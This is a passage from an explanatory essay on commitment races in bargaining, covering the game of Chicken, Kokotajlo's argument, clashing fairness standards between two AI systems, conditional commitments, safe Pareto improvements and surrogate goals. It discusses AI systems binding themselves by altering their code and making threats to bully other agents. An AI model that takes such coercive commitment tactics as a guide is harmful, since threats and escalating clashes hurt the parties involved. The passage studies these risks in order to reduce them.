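If c is the chance that Ben commits, committing is worth $60 × (1 − c) to Ann and waiting is worth $50 − $10 × c, so she does better by committing if c is below 20%. Economists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

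In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and they give in to credible threats, however unfairly the threats came about. The agent who commits first can therefore control what the others do.

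Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If Ben finds out about Ann's commitment before making his own, he gives way, even if she will not act on it for years. Each therefore wants to commit before learning much about the other, but the thinking they skip might have shown them that the commitment was bad. Kokotajlo observes that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each gains by committing sooner.

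Even well-intentioned commitments can backfire. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but have slightly different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, but Ann can use at most $50 of it. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $33.33 and Ben $66.67, which is two-thirds of the most each could get. If Ann follows the first standard and Ben the second, each will see the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

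One objection is that people seldom make ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its code. A friend of his once threatened, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have been far more dangerous if she could have made the commitment stick. Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless means making a great many commitments at once. When he first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it, and he is now glad that he could not truly commit himself. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

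An LDT agent who faces her exact copy has no reason to race to commit. If her procedure outputs "commit", the copy's does too, and both get nothing. She therefore waits and gets $50. This does not protect her against an agent who reasons differently.

### Making commitments conditional

Ann might do better with a commitment that depends on Ben's. For example, she could commit to demand $50 from anyone whose commitment has the same form as hers, and $60 from everyone else. Two people with this commitment split the money equally. Each must be able to inspect the other's commitment, as with programs that read each other's code.

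Other kinds of commitment are harder to deal with. If Ben has simply committed to $60, Ann's commitment leads to a clash. If she adds a clause that accepts $40 from people who have committed to $60, she gives Ben a reason to make that commitment. She could instead use Yudkowsky's rule and accept Ben's demand 83% of the time. Ben then averages $49.90, so he has no incentive to demand more than half, and if he sincerely believes that $60 is fair, they still usually reach a deal. But Ann must have chosen this response before Ben's commitment could influence her, and Ben must know about it before he commits.

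A compulsory waiting period could also prevent some clashes. Each side would announce its commitment, then confirm or withdraw it at the end of the period, knowing what the other had announced. If Ann and Ben both announced $60, they would discover the conflict while they could still avoid it. But each would prefer the other to withdraw, so they might play the same game of Chicken again. The arrangement also fails if either can make a binding commitment outside it.

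### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, that doesn't require the parties to agree on who should get what. When people delegate a negotiation to representatives, a safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the original negotiation would have turned out. The parties can therefore accept the change without knowing what that outcome would have been.

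Suppose that when Ann's and Ben's representatives both commit to $60, they end up in a fight that costs each side $40. Ann and Ben agree to replace the fight with an outcome in which neither gains or loses anything. They also instruct their representatives to keep negotiating exactly as if a fight would still cost each side $40.

| Representatives' choices | Original result | Result after the change |
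|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $50 each | $50 each |
| One commits, the other waits | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 |
| Both commit | −$40 each | $0 each |

Nobody does worse in any row, and both do better in the last one. The second instruction is essential. In the original game's equilibrium, each representative commits with probability 1/9 and each side averages $48.89. If they keep the same probabilities after the change, the average rises to $49.38. But if they notice that clashes no longer carry a penalty and adjust, the equilibrium probability of committing rises to 1/5 and the average falls to $48.00, less than in the original game.

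A single agent can use a similar device, called a surrogate goal. She might make herself care as much about the publication of some harmless document as about the publication of the damaging information. If a blackmailer then threatens to publish the harmless document instead, she responds as she would have to the original threat, but if he carries it out, she loses nothing she originally valued. For this to work, he has to believe that she will respond in the same way, and he needs some reason to switch threats.

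These devices make failed commitments less harmful but don't prevent them. They also don't determine how Ann and Ben should divide the $100, and each side has to trust that the other's representative won't take advantage of the milder penalty. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict involving AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

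### What an early commitment gives up

An agent who commits early has to rely on what she believes at the time. Suppose Ann thinks there is only a 5% chance that Ben will commit. She values committing at $57 and waiting at $49.50, so she commits. If the true chance is 50%, committing is worth only $30 and waiting is worth $45, and a little more investigation would have led her to wait.

A defender of updateless reasoning can answer that a policy may depend on later discoveries. Ann could adopt the policy "commit, unless I find out that Ben probably will". But if Ben can foresee that she will give way whenever she learns this, he has a reason to commit, and her knowledge costs her $10. To avoid this, she must ignore some of what she might learn about him, and choose what to ignore before she knows how useful it would be. An ideal reasoner with accurate initial probabilities could choose well,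 but someone who has not yet worked out how other agents reason may commit herself to a mistake.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about superintelligent AI, originally argued that an agent can easily resist another's influence by not simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that, if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, his proposal could stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. Committing without looking protects an agent from the other's influence, but if Ann and Ben both do it, neither will find out beforehand that the other is also demanding $60.

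One compromise would let an agent revise her policy when she thinks of a possibility she had never considered, but not when she learns which of the possibilities she had considered is true. The traveller would still pay the driver, since she had considered reaching the city. Ann could reconsider her demand if she had never imagined that Ben might use a different standard of fairness. But Ben might then try to profit by showing her possibilities she had overlooked, so she would also need a policy for deciding which of them to take seriously.

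The traveller in the desert can commit early at little risk because she already knows what the lift is worth and what she will pay for it. She will learn nothing in the city that would have made the bargain a bad one. Committing early is riskier for a bargainer who does not yet understand the other side, because he may not know the most important fact, whether the other side has committed too.
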